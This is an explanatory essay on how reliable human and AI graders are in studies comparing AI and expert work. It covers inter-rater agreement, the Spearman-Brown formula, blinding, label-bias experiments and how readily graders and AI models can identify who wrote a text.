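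Researchers seldom check whether graders are consistent with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, observe that existing collections of human scores for AI-written text contain no data on this. They measured it for three AI judges by running each one three times on the same summaries with the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. An AI judge is easy to run again, but a specialist who has just read 360 responses may not be willing to read them twice. Repeating 30 or 40 items would still give a useful estimate. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure self-consistency, since each psychiatrist scored each response once. Carelessness may therefore explain some of the smaller differences in their data, but not the 332 scores of 2.

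### The Spearman-Brown formula

If graders' errors are independent, averaging more of them makes the result more reliable, and a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 predicts by how much. It follows from the ICC formulas for one grader and for an average of k graders. With V for the variance in quality between items and E for the variance of all of one grader's errors, they are:

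ρ₁ = V / (V + E)

ρₖ = V / (V + E/k)

The first equation can be rearranged as E = V(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁. Substituting this into the second makes V cancel out, which leaves the Spearman-Brown formula:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

Solving for k gives the number of graders needed to reach a chosen reliability:

k = [ρₖ / (1 − ρₖ)] × [(1 − ρ₁) / ρ₁]

*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for AI systems, uses this version to decide how many people should rate each drawing. Its target is 0.75.

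In the diabetes study, an AI system and the specialists each answered 144 questions about 12 invented patients with real glucose readings. Three specialists then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They weren't told who wrote each answer and didn't rate their own. For the average of the six qualities, the ICC for one specialist was 0.272. For three specialists, the formula gives 3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.529. To reach 0.80, a common target, the study would have needed about eleven specialists (4 × 0.728 / 0.272 = 10.7).

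| Graders per answer | Overall quality | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The second grader adds 0.16 to the reliability of the overall score, and the eleventh adds less than 0.02. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) also found that the largest gain for essay scores came from adding a second grader. Clinical accuracy is much harder to score than overall quality, and scoring it reliably would take about 42 specialists. This is a problem because accuracy probably matters most to patients. The specialists agreed most on empathy and on how practical the advice was.

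The figure of eleven is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the single-grader ICC runs from 0.193 to 0.342, which puts the number of specialists between 8 and 17. The number also depends on which answers the specialists are comparing. The AI's answers scored higher on average than the clinicians', and some of the specialists' agreement came from this difference. The ICC was 0.154 among the AI's answers alone and 0.045 among the clinicians', so it would take about 22 specialists to rank the AI's answers reliably and about 85 to rank the clinicians'. Both estimates are rough, but eleven specialists would clearly be too few to decide which clinician gives the best advice.

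Agreement also drops near a pass mark. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people graded physics answers with an ICC of 0.88 overall, but 0.28 for the three answers of middling quality. Three answers are a very small sample, but a drop is expected when items are so close in quality.

### When the errors are not independent

The formula assumes that graders' errors are unrelated to each other and that added graders are as reliable as the first ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of AI judges and treats the result as an upper bound because those assumptions hold only approximately.

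Even a modest correlation between graders' errors limits how much a larger panel can reduce the error in the average score. Suppose each grader's typical error is one point. If the errors are independent, the average of eleven graders is typically off by 0.30 points. If any two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of eleven is typically off by 0.56 points, and no panel gets below 0.5. This problem can't be detected from the ICC, because errors that graders share look the same as real differences between items.

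Another difficulty is that graders can hold different standards. Across all eight criteria in the mental-health study, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, almost identical to the figures for diabetes. By the same formula, eleven graders would again be needed. But much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic. On the boundaries criterion, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and the strictest 2.1. In 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient one gave a response a 4, the strict one gave it a 2, and the average of those two scores, 3, matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

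Eleven psychiatrists would produce a steadier average, but it would still depend on how many of them wanted an explicit reminder. If the panel represents psychiatrists as a group, the average is a fair estimate of how they would score a response. It is a poor measure of whether the response is safe by any particular standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin and publishing separate scores for each approach. A crisis line could then at least use the scores of experts who share its policy.

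They also found that Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative (−0.203), and took this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. But the steady gap between the psychiatrists is enough to make alpha negative, because alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement. The ICC for the same criterion was positive (0.087), so the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together very slightly across responses.

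The psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could do the most harm. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points. Developers who train a safety filter on the averaged scores would be using the least reliable labels for some of the most dangerous conversations.

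### Why a comparison of groups can be sound when single scores are not

Scores that are too unreliable to rank individual reports can still show whether the AI's reports are better or worse than the analysts' on average. Suppose Lind alone scores all 100. With the same variances as before, reactions and noise put Lind's score for a single report off by about 1.7 points, but most of these errors cancel out over 50 reports. If we treat the two sets as separate samples, the typical error in the difference between their averages is √(7/50 + 7/50), or 0.53 points. Unlimited graders would reduce it only to 0.40, because the firm would still have only 50 questions. With 200 questions, Lind alone would reduce it to 0.26.

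*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges with workers' ratings of AI responses to job tasks, shows how much grouping ratings can help. The estimated reliability of the workers' average ratings was 0.065 for single tasks and 0.093 for occupations, but 0.731 for broad families of jobs. The ratings were therefore fairly good for comparing job families but nearly useless for choosing between two occupations.

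Averaging over reports doesn't remove a grader's reaction to one whole group, such as Lind's dislike of the AI's tone. To check for this, the firm has to calculate the difference between the AI and the analysts separately for each grader. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) did this in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. An AI system and 17 practising audiologists held consultations with a simulated patient in 58 cases, and two of four blinded graders scored each transcript. Agreement was moderate, with an ICC of 0.57 for one grader and 0.73 for the average of two. The AI scored 1.35 points higher than the audiologists on a five-point scale.

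All four graders scored the AI higher, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. Leaving out any one grader still gave a difference of 1.10 to 1.60 points, so no single grader produced the result. When the same grader scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 pairs. The moderate ICC is therefore no reason to doubt that these graders preferred the AI's consultations.

The size of the AI's advantage is much less certain than its direction, since the largest estimate is nearly four times the smallest. Four graders are also a small sample of audiologists. If audiologists were evenly split between favouring the AI and the humans, four chosen at random would all favour the AI one time in sixteen. The comparison between languages is weaker still. The AI led by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but the grader with the largest gap scored only Chinese consultations. Without that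 grader, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3, which roughly halves the difference between the languages. Li, Mo and colleagues also warn that they used the same 21-item rubric to develop the AI system. Every grader used it, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric favoured the AI.

In the diabetes study, the AI had a smaller but still clear lead of 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87). That interval is probably too narrow for diabetes specialists in general, because the statistical model accounts for differences in how severely specialists grade but not in how much they prefer the AI's answers. It therefore leaves out the chance that another six specialists would have liked those answers less. The specialists also correctly identified the source in 80.7% of ratings, so some of their preference may have been a reaction to the source.

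Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had much weaker evidence in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*. They tested whether access to a library of research methods helps AI systems write better plans for finding cancer biomarkers, which are measurable signs of how a patient will respond to treatment. Two blinded experts scored 21 plans from 1 to 7. On average, plans written with the library scored 0.39 points higher, but the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 points. The ICC for one expert was −0.15.

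The ICC is a share of variation, so its true value can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be. Researchers estimate the ICC by subtracting the spread they would expect from graders' errors alone, and in a small sample of similar items this can subtract too much. All 21 plans answered the same request, so there may have been little difference in quality to detect. The Spearman-Brown formula is meaningless when the ICC is negative. With an ICC of −0.15, it gives eight experts a reliability of 24, although the maximum is 1.

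Yao and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because the effect was smaller than the gap between the experts. That gap is a reason for caution about scores on single plans, but it can average out over many plans, so it doesn't settle whether the library helped. The confidence interval is more informative. It runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with no effect. With four times as many plans and the same average scores, the interval would be about half as wide and exclude zero, even if the two experts disagreed just as much. A third and fourth expert would still be needed to check that the preference wasn't peculiar to the first two.

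### Small panels in safety decisions

AI developers also use expert scores to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The panels are often small, because few people have the expertise and each session takes a long time. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic concludes that the model can't replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It bases this partly on automated tests and partly on experts who probed the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part, three of them in chemistry.

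On the scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search, 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two of the chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, a score that none of them gave. The median is 3, but it would have been 0 if one of the first two had also given a 0.

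The third expert's score of 0 is hard to explain because each expert rated a different scenario, which they had developed with the model. The 0 could reflect a severe grader, a harder scenario, less practice in getting useful answers from an AI, or a weakness in the model that the other two experts missed. Having all three experts score all three transcripts would have separated some of these explanations with little extra work.

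Anthropic also points out that no expert has yet given a model a 4, but with so few experts, this is limited reassurance. If nine randomly chosen experts all score a model below 4, the share of experts in that pool who would give it a 4 could still be as high as 28%, with 95% confidence. For three experts, the upper limit is 63%.

Other evidence from the same panel depends less on the number of experts. Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor rated the new model equal or lower, and a grader's severity cancels out when the same person rates both. The reviewers also recorded specific faults, such as calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. One expert is enough to establish such an error, since others can check it. A panel of three therefore provides much stronger evidence that a model makes serious mistakes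 than of how much it helps on average.

In a separate exercise on a defensive problem, five teams of biologists and AI specialists wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish plans by teams with subject specialists from those by generalist teams. Anthropic concludes that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. Noisy grading would have produced the same result, and readers can't tell which explanation is right without a measure of how well the graders agreed.

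### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. Three of them concern human graders:

| Subject | Needed for half credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
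| The graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| The grading | What the instructions covered and whether grading was blinded | How many graders scored each item and how the developer settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |

If there are too few questions for a statistic, the developer should say so and describe the disagreements in words. It should also point out any disagreement that matters for the conclusion, as Anthropic did by reporting the chemistry expert's score of 0. The developer can keep sensitive details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body that confirms it has seen them.

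The standard is written for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), and McCaslin and colleagues caution that it isn't sufficient for exercises where experts probe a model freely. Many of its questions about graders still apply there, since readers need to know the size of a panel whatever it was scoring. The standard also covers only reporting, so a developer with two poorly matched graders can earn full credit by describing them accurately.

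The criterion on agreement is the weakest of the three. A developer can earn half credit just by stating that agreement was high, which can mean little when nearly every item fails, as with the Remote Labor Index's 94.4%. A developer can earn full credit by reporting a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two graders' scores and so ignores how harshly each one scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, AI judges whose average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale all had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. When a decision depends on whether a model reaches a 4, the graders' harshness can determine the outcome. Developers could supply most of the missing information by publishing each expert's scores without names, which would take one line for a panel of three.

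## What blinding hides and how much difference it makes

Under STREAM, a developer has to say whether its grading was blinded, but a bare "yes" doesn't tell readers what was hidden from the graders. The consulting firm could hide any one of at least five facts from Lind without hiding the others: who wrote a report, which experimental group it belongs to, what score Okafor gave it, what the study is testing, and who is paying.

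### Five things a grader may not know

Blinded grading usually means that the grader did not know the source of the work. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health*, three clinicians rated each summary of an invented patient's record without knowing whether a clinician or an AI had written it. The raters came from the same pool as the clinicians who wrote the human summaries, so they may well have known what the study was testing.

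When all the work comes from one source, blinding should hide the experimental group, which in a clinical trial is the treatment each patient received. AI systems wrote all 21 of the cancer research plans that Yao and colleagues tested. A grader could know this and still be blind to which plans had drawn on the library of methods.

Seeing another grader's score can undermine a grader's blinding. In some trials, a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received reviews the verdicts of doctors who do. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, a 2012 review by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, excluded such trials, partly because the committee often knows what the doctor decided. The doctor's hopes can then influence the committee through the verdict. Hiding the verdict prevents this, but it doesn't blind the doctor. In the trials that the review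 included, neither assessor saw the other's results, but one of them still knew the treatment.

A grader can also be told where a text came from without knowing the hypothesis. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, gave 30 translation students a human translation labelled as AI and an AI translation labelled as human. The experiment would have failed if the students had known it was testing the effect of the labels.

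The firm could hide who is paying by recruiting Lind through an agency that doesn't name its client, so Lind would have no client to please. But if the reports still carried their authors' names, Lind would know which ones the AI had written.

### Blinded, external and anonymous graders

Blinding limits what a grader knows. An external grader comes from outside the team whose work is being tested, and an anonymous grader's name is never revealed to the work's authors. The clinicians who rated the record summaries were blinded but not external. A journal reviewer is often external and anonymous but not blinded, because the reviewer sees the authors' names.

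An external grader has less to gain from the result, and an anonymous one can give a low score without worrying about the author's reaction, but both may still dislike work because an AI produced it. In *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, internal and external specialists both judged scan reports without knowing who had written them, so a difference in blinding could not have explained a disagreement between the two groups.

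### Experiments that change only the label

If Lind knows which reports the AI wrote and scores them lower, the cause could be the reports themselves or Lind's knowledge of who wrote them. Researchers separate the two by showing readers the same text under different labels. They often report the effect of the label as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that disclosing AI involvement often lowers trust and appreciation. Newer results are more mixed.

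One large experiment with professional readers found no penalty for disclosing AI use. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, they randomly varied whether a note beside the code said that its author had used AI, and whether the author had a junior or a senior title. The AI note made no detectable difference to ratings of the author's competence (d = −0.07) or of the code. The junior title lowered competence ratings by 0.18 points and code ratings by 0.15 points on standardised scales. If the firm's graders responded like these engineers, removing job titles from the analysts' reports would reduce bias more than removing mentions of AI.

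Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they didn't mark others down for using it. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent (d = −0.31). That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46), and it was close to zero among those who had (d = −0.02).

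The Microsoft result is less reassuring for tests of AI systems than it looks, because nobody checked whether each engineer had noticed the AI note. Some clearly had, since AI came up in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the note, compared with 7 of 236 without it. But if only half the engineers noticed it, the effect on those who did would be about twice the measured average.

The note also named a person as the author and AI as that person's tool, whereas in GDPval or the firm's study the AI does the whole job. In an older experiment that Butler and colleagues describe, Huang and colleagues presented code changes as a machine's unaided work, and engineers rejected them more often than changes labelled as human work. AI judges also seem to treat unaided AI work differently from AI-assisted work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that they rated research papers lower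 when told that AI had done all the work, but found no evidence of bias when AI had only assisted.

Cao and Zhou found a larger penalty. Thirty students saw swapped labels and another 30 saw the true ones, so each translation appeared under both an AI label and a human one. The students scored the translations for fidelity, fluency and completeness, giving an average of 12.35 out of 15 under an AI label and 13.67 under a human one (d = 0.65). The experiment used only two translations, and its readers were still in training, so the figure may not apply to professional translators.

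An AI label can lower a text's scores even when readers prefer the AI's work. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) had 500 people rate written advice, and varied the true source and the label separately. Advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60, against 3.91 for advice labelled as human (d = −0.26). But advice actually written by an AI averaged 4.05, against 3.46 for human advice (d = 0.53), a lead of 0.59 points when both labels appeared equally often. If the AI label lowers the score of any text by the same 0.31 points, true labels would have cut that lead by about half, to 0.28.

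In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers compared pairs of passages imitating a literary style, and accurate authorship labels erased the AI's lead. Readers chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The human label also named the French novelist Raymond Queneau, so some of the shift may reflect his reputation rather than a preference for people over machines.

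Sometimes the label changes beliefs about the work but not its score. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a 200-word story labelled as human-written, AI-written, or not labelled at all. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment. But readers who saw the human label estimated that the story had taken about two and a half hours to write, far longer than readers who saw the AI label estimated. The label might therefore have biased scores on a rubric that rewarded effort.

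Labels may also affect how closely people read. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers distinguished most sharply between styles of advice when they believed an AI had written it. When they believed an expert had written it, their ratings of the styles differed mainly on readability. An unblinded grader might therefore read the AI's reports more closely than the analysts' and find more faults in them, which would make the comparison unfair even if every fault were real.

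These effects range from none to moderately large, depending on the readers and on the AI role stated on the label. There is no standard correction the firm could apply to unblinded scores afterwards.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Label experiments mostly use short texts and readers with little at stake. Medical researchers have tested how blinding affects judgments of real outcomes, such as whether a wound has healed. The 2012 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues covers 21 trials in which two assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, but only one knew each patient's treatment.

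They compared the odds ratios from blinded and unblinded assessors. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment worked. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a lower ratio favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which made the treatments look considerably better.

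Blinded and unblinded assessors still agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Even a few changed verdicts can shift a trial's result. Suppose a blinded assessor finds 30 failures among 100 treated patients and 40 among 100 controls. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (40/60), or 0.64. An unblinded assessor gives the same verdicts, except that they count six of the treated patients' failures as successes. The odds ratio becomes (24/76) / (40/60), or 0.47. The assessors agree on 97% of patients, but the odds ratio has fallen by about a quarter.

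In the real trials, unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. The bias came from the extra leniency towards treated patients. Equal leniency towards everyone would have done little harm, much like Lind's severity.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 16 trials that used scores, such as ratings of wrinkles or panic symptoms. Unblinded assessors put the benefit 0.23 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40), exaggerating the 0.34 found by blinded assessors by 68%. The trial with the most bias used a wrinkle scale with a published ICC of 0.87, so good agreement between graders did not prevent bias.

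That trial also shows why 0.23 may overstate the effect of blinding alone. Its unblinded assessor was the doctor who had given the treatment and examined each face in person, while the blinded assessors worked from photographs. Across the ten trials where the method of assessment differed in this way, the gap averaged 0.30 standard deviations. In the six trials where both assessors used the same method, it averaged 0.09, with an interval that included zero. Both estimates are rough, but some of the overall gap may come from assessing patients in person rather than from photographs.

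A larger study, on which Hróbjartsson also worked, later found no average effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 1.01 times that from blinded ones (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). The result surprised the researchers, who still recommend blinding.

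Both findings can be right, partly because they come from different comparisons. In the earlier reviews, two assessors judged the same patients. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and also tend to find smaller benefits, which would mask any exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some supposedly blinded assessors may also have discovered the treatment, which would make the two sets of trials look more alike. An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, also found a clear effect within trials and almost none between them.

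The findings are also closer than they appear, since a true average ratio of about 0.9 would fit inside both intervals. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled comparisons within 83 trials and got 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which is also consistent with 0.9. Imprecision can't explain every null result, though. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and got a ratio of 1.00 for unblinded assessors, with a narrow interval (0.94 to 1.07). But it studied side effects, where an assessor's hopes may matter less, and it too compared separate trials.

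Averages can also hide large errors in both directions. Across the 21 trials in the 2012 review, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Much of that range is due to chance, but Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that a conscientious assessor may overcompensate for an expected bias and favour the control group.

For subjective scores, the comparisons within trials are good evidence that knowing the source can change a result, even when graders mostly agree. MetaBLIND is a reason not to assume that every unblinded study exaggerates, or to discount unblinded results by a fixed percentage. Such a discount would make even less sense for AI. In most trials, the assessors probably hope the new treatment works, whereas people who grade AI work may hope it wins or loses, depending on whether they work for the developer or fear for their jobs.

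The firm could measure the effect in its own study by copying the design of the earlier reviews. It would draw graders at random from a pool, tell half of them who wrote each report, and collect one informed and one blinded score for each of the 100 reports. With the variances used earlier (4 for quality, 1 for severity and 3 for the remainder), the typical error in the estimated effect on the gap between the AI and the analysts would be 0.57 points. If the firm instead gave 50 reports to informed graders and the other 50 to blinded graders, still with two scores each, the error would be 0.98 points, because differences in quality between the two halves would no longer cancel out.

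### A study with insiders and outsiders

*Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2026) used both blinded and unblinded experts, but not in a way that could isolate the effect of blinding. Human researchers had already analysed life-story interviews with 24 hospital patients, about 150,000 words in all, and sorted them into 12 themes. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus) then analysed the same interviews.

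Four experts scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as credibility and grounding in the interviews. Two were internal experts who had written the human analysis and knew the source of the other analyses. The two external experts read the original interviews, and the organisers told them only that they were judging "four distinct methods" of analysis. The human analysis averaged 4.56, Gemini's 4.21, Claude's 3.68 and GPT-4o's 2.65. The gap between the human analysis and Gemini's was not statistically significant.

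The averages pool all four experts, so half of the scores came from people grading their own work against competing work, although the paper's abstract describes the result as coming from experts "in the blinded mode". The paper gives no separate averages for the two pairs of experts.

Even separate averages for the internal and external experts would not show the effect of blinding, because the two pairs differed in other ways. The internal experts had written the human analysis, so they had a stake in it and already knew the interviews. They had also just searched the AI analyses for overlap with their own themes, and the organisers had instructed the models to imitate the lead researcher's style. The external experts had to justify their scores in writing, which may have made them more careful. With only two experts in each group, one severe grader could account for much of any gap. The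 external experts were also not complete outsiders, since an ethics note describes all the participants in the expert study as co-authors.

The experts agreed least about the human analysis, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 compared with 0.84 for Gemini's, and their scores for it varied mostly between 4 and 5. The internal pair may have given their own work the 5s and the blinded external pair the 4s, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Comparing the blinded pair with a third pair, external but told the sources, would have tested the effect of blinding. Comparing the third pair with the internal pair would have tested the effect of having written the human analysis.

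### From blinded scores to a claim about quality

Suppose the AI's reports come out a point ahead of the analysts', and the firm argues that the graders were blinded, so the difference in scores is a difference in quality. The argument needs six premises:

| Premise | Does the evidence here support it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the graders who wrote each report | Yes, if the firm describes how it kept this from them |
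| The graders did not work it out for themselves | No |
| Graders who don't know the source can't reward or punish it | Yes |
| Apart from quality, no other difference between the two sets of reports affected the scores | No |
| The gap is too large to be an accident of which graders and questions the firm chose | No, blinding has no bearing on this |
| The graders scored the kind of quality that the firm cares about | No, blinding has no bearing on this |

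Reports of blinding often omit the procedure. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All reported blinding, but five did not say how they maintained it.

Graders who don't know the source of a piece of work can't reward or punish that source, almost by definition. The label experiments and the comparisons within trials show that at least some graders do so when they know the source. But blinding doesn't prevent this bias if graders guess the source, and the diabetes specialists in the study by Guo and colleagues usually guessed it correctly.

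The premise about other differences is hard to satisfy, because AI and human work rarely differ in quality alone. The human analysis of the interviews was 2,031 words long and GPT-4o's was 220, and removing the labels did not hide that difference. Readers of the financial advice could still tell an expert's advice from an AI's by how each communicated. A preference for one style may reflect quality or only familiarity, and blinded scores don't distinguish between the two.

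The firm can conclude from the blinding only that the one-point gap did not come from somebody telling the graders which reports the AI had written.

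## When graders can tell who did the work

Lind may work out who wrote each report even if the names are removed, because other clues remain. Patwardhan and colleagues list several that were still present in GDPval after the organisers had cleaned the file names. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Faults in the work were also clues. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares until the researchers changed its instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply files they had promised. These faults are a harder problem than em dashes because a client would care about them too. A grader is right to mark down a PDF full of black squares, but the squares also suggest that no professional made it.

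### How well people recognise AI writing

People differ widely in how well they spot AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge whether short non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Half were by AI. The four people who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used AI for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles in the same set and mislabelled only 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

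The majority vote overstates the threat to blinding, because graders usually score alone and some of the five readers were much less reliable than the group. One recognized every article by Claude as AI-written, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a person, this reader recognized none of its articles.

Other studies mostly find that people are bad at recognising AI work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of whether people can recognise AI-made text, images and voices. Seventeen concluded that people couldn't reliably do better than chance. For example, twenty oral and facial surgeons correctly classified 54% of full-length research manuscripts in their own field. But two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements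 with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos calculates margins of error from the number of readers, not the number of texts they read, so even these two don't count as statistically better than chance. The review is therefore good evidence that many readers can't spot AI writing, but weak evidence that any particular panel can't.

Knowing a subject is also different from knowing how AI writes about it. The surgeons knew their subject, while Russell and colleagues' best readers knew how AI writes. Graders increasingly have both kinds of experience. For example, nearly all the Microsoft engineers in the label experiment used AI to write code.

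AI systems are now much better than most people at telling who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models without web access a single text and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Removing names therefore does little to blind an AI judge, and a human grader could paste a report into a chatbot and ask who wrote it.

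The models' explanations also show that an organiser would have to remove many small habits. The models associated GPT with curly quotation marks and no comma before the last item in a list, Claude with spaces around its dashes, and Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. People have recognisable habits too. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. If the firm's analysts have published a lot, an AI judge may recognise them individually.

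### Hiding the style and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to strip out the formatting, as *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* did with 15 human papers on detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Experts rated these alongside five AI papers. Research papers lose little from this, because conferences usually set the template anyway.

It leaves the wording and the ideas, though, and the experts may have recognised some of the human papers. The organisers chose those papers from three conferences, giving priority to the most cited, and every expert had published on AI in healthcare for more than five years. An expert who has read a paper before knows that a person wrote it, regardless of its formatting. METR raised a similar worry about maintainers who might recognise code changes from their own projects. The paper on the medical system doesn't report asking the experts to guess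 which papers were the AI's, so readers can't tell how well the stripping worked.

In GDPval, stripping the formatting would have removed part of what the client wanted. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results and did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Converting everything to plain text would have hidden these formatting differences and might have reversed the order of the two models.

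Patwardhan and colleagues left style and content unchanged "to preserve sample identity", presumably so that graders would judge what each model actually produced. That seems the right choice for a test of finished work, but it means that GDPval's win rates include any bias graders have for or against work they recognise as AI-made.

A more thorough remedy is for the consulting firm to have an editor or an AI system rewrite all 100 reports in one style. This would remove the em dashes, but also real differences in clarity. A muddled report might become readable, and the rewriter might correct one mistake and introduce another. If the AI's reports were better only because they were clearer, they would lose their advantage. Okafor and Lind's scores would then reflect the reports' findings and reasoning, which may be worth knowing, but clients would not receive the versions they scored.

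Rewriting may not hide the source. Russell and colleagues put 30 AI articles through an extra round of AI paraphrasing, and the five experienced readers still classified all 60 articles in that batch correctly by majority vote. But the researchers paraphrased only the AI articles. If the firm rewrote both sets, graders could no longer tell them apart so easily by their wording.

The choice of content might still distinguish the reports. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who came up with a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas but an AI had written or edited the prose, Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. When an AI had done everything, it credited the ideas to AI 89% of the time. Some of the edited texts had barely changed, so the 99% figure may be lower for complete rewrites. An AI judge could probably still tell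 many of the firm's rewritten reports apart, though human graders may find it harder.

The firm could also mix in work from other sources, such as reports by two more AI systems and by analysts who used AI to polish their prose. Lind might still recognise AI phrasing, but could no longer use it to tell which group a report belonged to. The original reports would stay unchanged, though experts would have to spend more hours grading. The polished reports would have to be added to the analysts' own reports rather than replace them. Otherwise the comparison would miss any weakness in the analysts' writing, and the firm would no longer be measuring its AI against unaided analysts. Adding only reports by other AI systems would do more to hide which AI wrote a report than to hide that an AI wrote it.

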